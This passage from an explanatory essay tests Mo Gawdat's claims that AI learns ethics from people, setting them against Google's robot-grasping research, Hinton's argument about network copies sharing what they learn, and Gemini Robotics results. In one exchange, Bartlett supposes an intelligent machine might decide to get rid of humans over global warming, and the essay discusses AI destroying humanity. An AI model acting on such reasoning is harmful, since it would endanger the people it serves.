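For Gawdat, though, the likeness to children matters mostly because children copy their parents. He told Rifkind that people use AI mainly for selling, gambling, spying and killing, and that this upbringing will turn the machines into "supervillains". He gave Bartlett the example of Superman, who became a hero because his adoptive parents taught him to protect and serve. He said that AI will take its ethics from the way people treat it and one another, and that it would be enough for 1% of us to set a good example.

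The grasp predictor could not have learned any ethics from the people around it. Its training examples consisted of pictures of a bin, a movement, and a 1 or a 0 for the result, none of which depended on the staff's morals. Human preferences came in through the choice of what to count as a success. If the researchers had marked every grasp of a fragile object as a failure, the arms would have learned to leave fragile objects alone. That is a kind of upbringing, but only the people who design the training take part in it.

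The parenting argument is more plausible for chatbots, which Gawdat had in mind by 2023. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers train them further on people's judgements of their answers, so human conduct does shape them. But a conversation doesn't change the underlying network unless the developer later trains on it, so a polite user has much less influence than a parent. A chatbot trained on descriptions of both kindness and cruelty can also produce either, so its developers have to do more than expose it to good examples.

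Rifkind raised a more practical doubt, asking why it should be any easier to change everybody else when Gawdat had already given up on the advertisers, technology companies and warmongers who use AI. "It's not," Gawdat replied. "But it is the only way."

Two things Gawdat told Bartlett are also in tension. When Bartlett suggested that an intelligent machine might look at global warming and logically decide to get rid of humans, Gawdat thought a more intelligent machine would see killing people as a stupid answer. Yet he had just said that when intelligent people don't care about the harm they do, the fault is in their values and not their intelligence. If that is also true of machines, making them more intelligent will not make them kinder. If greater intelligence does make them kinder, there is little need for people to be good parents to them.

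### Copies that share what they learn

In Rifkind's account, Gawdat saw in the arms where the technology was heading, which he summed up as "we're creating God". Picking up toys is very weak evidence for that. Gawdat told Bartlett that most neural networks built so far were specialists, each good at one thing, and that general intelligence would require combining many of them. The arms were such specialists, though the way they improved together is better evidence for his fears.

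Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, has made the argument more carefully. In a BBC interview that May, he compared copies of a digital network to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The copies can share what they learn because they contain the same adjustable numbers. Each copy can learn from different experience, and a computer can then combine the changes to those numbers and give them to every copy. People can't transfer the connections in their brains, so they have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to learn it again.

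Google's arms worked in much this way, though they pooled recordings of their attempts and waited for a network update. Google DeepMind has since made skills easier to transfer between different robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to The Next Web, engineers can adapt one of them to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training.

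Sharing gives a network more experience, but more experience may bring only modest gains. In the 2016 tests, each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by a little over a quarter. If that trend had continued, the arms would have needed about 17 million attempts to reduce the rate to 4%. In 2018, QT-Opt reached 4% with about 580,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the robots and objects were different, but improving the method seems to have helped far more than adding a few arms could have.

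Progress outside the laboratory was slow. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent seven years on Everyday Robots, the project Brøndmo led, and closed it in February 2023. By then its robots could sort rubbish and help clean researchers' desks. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* describes a disagreement among Google's experts about how to get a robot to do something as simple as picking up an apple. Some wanted to combine learning with hand-written instructions, while others, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, wanted the robot to learn the whole task. Brøndmo came to believe that learning whole tasks would require data from many thousands of robots, perhaps millions, before robots could do more than narrow, well-defined tasks. His experience supports the idea of sharing data between robots, but it suggests that fourteen arms were far too few.

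The table's figures for Gemini Robotics 2 come from Google DeepMind's own tests, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| System | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's arms, 2016 | Pick up any object from a bin | 80–82.5% |
| QT-Opt, 2018 | Pick up any unfamiliar object from a bin | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Humanoid robot picks up objects from a table | 68.4% |
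| | Humanoid robot picks up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| | Two-fingered grippers pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Humanoid robot sorts metal brackets in car factories | 96% |

The lower figures for July 2026 do not mean that robots had got worse, because the early arms only had to end up holding something, whereas a humanoid has to control its whole body as well as its hand. Finer work was still difficult. With a more dexterous hand, the same robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it succeeded in 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag.

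The November result involves a task oddly close to the one at the start of Gawdat's story, where car-factory robots could not pick up sheet metal if it had moved slightly. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, when Parada described it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. Gasgoo reported in *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) that a humanoid robot using the model sorted loose metal brackets into containers in trials at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, failing about once in 25 attempts.

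According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), the trials were a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast the production line ran. Even so, a robot was now doing roughly the job Gawdat had described, more than ten years after Google's arms began practising.

That is far from a skill spreading over a weekend, but it barely weakens Hinton's argument. Each attempt by a robot takes time because its arm has to move and objects have to fall, and every extra robot costs money. A program that practises in software can make many more attempts in the same time, and AI has improved much faster in software than in robotics. Gawdat took his example from robotics, where sharing helps but the need for physical practice slows progress.

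### Leaving Google and the danger from people

Gawdat says he decided to leave Google when he saw the yellow ball, but he stayed until 2018, about two years later if he saw it in 2016. Later in the interview with Bartlett, he explained his change of career differently. He said he would not have written his first book or become an author and podcaster if his son Ali had not died, and that Ali "triggered all of this". Ali died before Google's arms had started practising.

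He also does not seem to have turned against the laboratory. He told Rifkind that Google X had been "a playground", and Rifkind thought he still spoke of it fondly. In any case, his resignation can only show how strongly he felt. The wider case for AI risk depends on other evidence, such as how current AI systems behave when researchers test them.

By 2023 Gawdat said he did not fear the machines themselves. He put the chance of killer robots hunting people in the streets at zero. He also saw no chance, for at least the next 50 to 100 years, that an AI would destroy humanity by accident or clear people away like pests. He reasoned that humans armed with AI would do terrible damage first. That might make the later disasters less likely, but it doesn't rule them out, because people might avoid the first disaster or survive it. In 2026 he still saw the main danger in people directing AI against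 others.

This fear has little to do with what he says he learned from the ball. Someone who wants to use AI as a weapon needs it to work and follow orders, not to be sentient or have free will. But Gawdat's hope depends on machines that can refuse orders. He told Bartlett that one day somebody will order them to kill a million people, and they will ask, "are you stupid?"
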